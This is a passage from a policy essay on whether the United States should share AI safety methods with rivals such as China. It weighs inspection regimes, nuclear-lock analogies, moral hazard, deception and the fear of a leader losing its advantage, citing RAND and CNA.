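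The independent checks are the part of the compact that could show which governments intend to cooperate. A state that planned to hide a dangerous programme could still promise to disclose risks, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Such a state would find it harder to accept inspectors with the right to check its declarations against its laboratories' records. G20 governments usually agree on texts by consensus, so the members with the most to hide can press for weaker checks.

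### The case against helping a rival

Opponents of sharing fear that it will strengthen an adversary. A safety method may let China release models it would otherwise have held back, and a more reliable model is also more useful to an army. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) acknowledges these risks. It cites the nuclear locks to argue that the United States may want to keep its competitors safer in its own interest, but suggests that it may be less risky to avoid technical help and focus on risk management or incident reporting.

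That advice reduces the danger but also some of the benefit. If a Chinese laboratory lacks a method for keeping control of a powerful agent, a shared reporting form won't provide one. Sharing such a method could also make the Chinese model more capable, so the United States would have to decide whether it feared that more than an uncontrolled model. The choice was easier in 1962 because a lock on a Soviet warhead didn't make the warhead more powerful.

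Some also worry that help with safety encourages recklessness. A government that trusts the locks on its weapons may keep more of them ready to fire, and a developer that trusts a borrowed safeguard may release a model sooner. The sender can't prevent this, but it can share warnings and tests that reveal danger before sharing tools that make a risky model easier to release.

The risk of deception is a stronger objection to sharing information for reassurance than to sharing it for safety. A false incident report can mislead its recipient, but a useful safety method works whoever supplied it, provided the recipient can inspect it for hidden flaws. CNA (2023), a research organisation that advises the American government, found from nuclear history that cooperation with adversaries depends partly on whether a side would lose more by being caught cheating than it would gain by cheating. It recommended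 cooperating in areas where neither side would benefit disproportionately.

The leader's fear of losing its advantage is the hardest objection to answer. Patell and Guest showed that if the first country to build much more powerful AI could dominate the others, even a costly disclosure beforehand might not reveal whether it would do so. A rival would want limits on what the winner could do, and incident reports would not provide them, however many were shared. If both governments instead expect to remain powerful for decades, each has more reason to value the other's warnings and to protect its own reputation for giving them.
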